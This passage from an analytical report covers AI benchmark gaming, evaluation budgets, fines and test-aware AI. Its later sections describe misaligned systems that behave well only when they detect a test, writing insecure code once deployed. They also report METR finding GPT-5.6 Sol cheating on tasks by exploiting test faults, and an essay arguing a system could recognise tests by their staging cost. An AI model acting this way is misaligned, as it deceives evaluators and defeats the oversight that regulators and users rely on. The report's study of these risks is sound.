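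They also trained a model on different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. In the terms used for schools, this looks more like coaching than learning. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

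None of this proves that anyone meant to deceive. Chatbot Arena allowed the private tests, and companies normally choose between several finished versions of a model. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they can't show that Meta published the best of its 27 versions. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) used published scores on two collections of tests to calculate, for each AI model, the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to put it at the top of the leaderboard. They assumed that training on a test gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else.

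| Collection | Ranking by average score | Ranking by share of rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects | 44.5 subjects |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks | 22 tasks |

These figures are for the median model. Under the average score, 14% of the models in the MMLU comparison could reach the top by cheating on five subjects or fewer, but this share is very uncertain because there were only 22 models. Leaked data might improve a score only partly and might make the model worse at other things, so cheating would usually take more effort than these figures reflect. The study measures how exposed a ranking is to cheating and presents no evidence that anyone cheated.

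A regulator cares more about which systems pass than which one ranks first, but how it combines scores matters for the same reason. Suppose a system scores 60% in each of 20 areas and the regulator requires an average of 80%. The developer can pass by training on the exact questions in 10 areas. If the regulator requires 80% in every area, the developer has to train on the questions in all 20. The stricter rule requires no extra tests, but it would fail more safe systems by chance.

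Volkswagen's engineers admitted to installing software that recognised the test, but for AI developers these studies establish only private attempts, exposure to test questions and an incentive to use both. That developers intended to game the tests is a suspicion. A law that punished only deliberate gaming would probably catch very little. Singh and colleagues suggest simpler rules, such as publishing every score and limiting each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. A regulator could enforce these rules without proving intent.

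### Collecting the fine

All the calculations with a penalty F assume that the developer pays it. A court might cut or cancel the fine, and an appeal might last for years. If the developer expects to pay 70% of the €100 million, four years late, and discounts later costs by 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about €48 million today. In the running example, a penalty below €60 million can't deter evasion at any budget, so this fine wouldn't deter it. The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models is new, so it isn't yet clear how much the EU will collect.

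If the bad publicity from getting caught also costs the developer €30 million, however, the required budget falls to €3.10 million.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent when developers can evade detection, because a violation damages a developer's reputation only if someone discovers it. The deterrent also depends on customers caring about harm to other people. Reputation can still influence a developer indirectly, through its customers. *Market Incentives* models an AI supply chain in which the supplier has no reputation to lose, but its business customers do, and they will pay more for an AI system that doesn't damage their reputations.

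### When the AI system adapts to the test

In all the models so far, only the developer reacts to being tested. Kovařík and colleagues ask what changes if the AI system does too. They assume only that it behaves as if it were planning, not that it has desires or understanding.

In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, releases it if it never misbehaves, and then uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned assistant would rather write insecure code than secure code once it is in use.

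| How a misaligned system behaves | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Insecure results in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time, whatever happens | about 0.004% | 100 |
| Can always tell a test from real use | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can't tell them apart and plans accordingly | about 37% | 10 |

The first row shows the usual reasoning behind safety tests, and in the second, tests are worthless. The third is the best a tester can hope for against a system that plans. Such a system misbehaves about once in 1,000 times, which balances the risk of getting caught against the gain from misbehaving after release. After it passes every test, there is still about a 27% chance that it is misaligned.

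Doubling the number of tests would not lower the 37%, because the system would misbehave half as often, producing about 5 insecure results instead of 10. Extra testing limits the damage but doesn't improve the verdict. The formula also has its own deterrence threshold. If the value the system puts on being in use and behaving well is just over a thousandth of the value it puts on misbehaving, 1,000 tests are enough to make it behave all the time.

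The case in between is harder to budget for. If the system can sometimes be certain that it is in real use, it may do best to behave well whenever it has any doubt. It then passes every test, and more tests of the same kind reveal nothing. If instead the tests are often recognizable, the system may misbehave when it sees no sign of one, and extra tests can help to catch it. A regulator would have to know which situation it faced before it could estimate the benefit of spending another million.

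Fines don't directly change how a system behaves. A developer might do all the required safety work, spend nothing on evasion, and still unknowingly submit a system that adapts to the test. A fine can give the developer a reason to look for such behaviour, but an experiment in which people disguise unsafe systems would not measure how often systems adapt without the developer's knowledge.

AI systems already interfere with test results in a simpler way, by cheating on the tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the system exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

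| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Repeating the tasks would narrow each interval but would not show which row to use. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the system was not far ahead of its rivals. It noted that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a system cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the system.

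METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, since that model might have become better at hiding it. Checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which pre-release tests don't provide.

METR conducted this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on its private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

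In an online essay, Vojta and a co-author suggest that a capable, misaligned system could recognize tests without spotting a flaw in them. It could estimate what its situation would have cost to stage, and treat anything too expensive for a tester as real. The situations in which an AI system could do the most damage involve large amounts of genuine, consistent information, so they are the most expensive to imitate. If that is right, such a system could behave well in every test a regulator could afford.

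The argument is conditional, and Vojta and the co-author don't claim that such systems are likely. They admit they have no formal proof, and they don't suggest giving up on tests. They discuss limiting what the system can see both in tests and in use, which would make a convincing test cheaper, but doubt this would work for the most important tasks, because those need the most information.

Publicly committing to a large evaluation budget helps a regulator deter developers, but it also reveals the most that any test could have cost. The regulator could announce how often it tests and keep the cost of each test secret. It would also need to reserve some money for monitoring systems after release, when it can observe real situations without paying to stage them.
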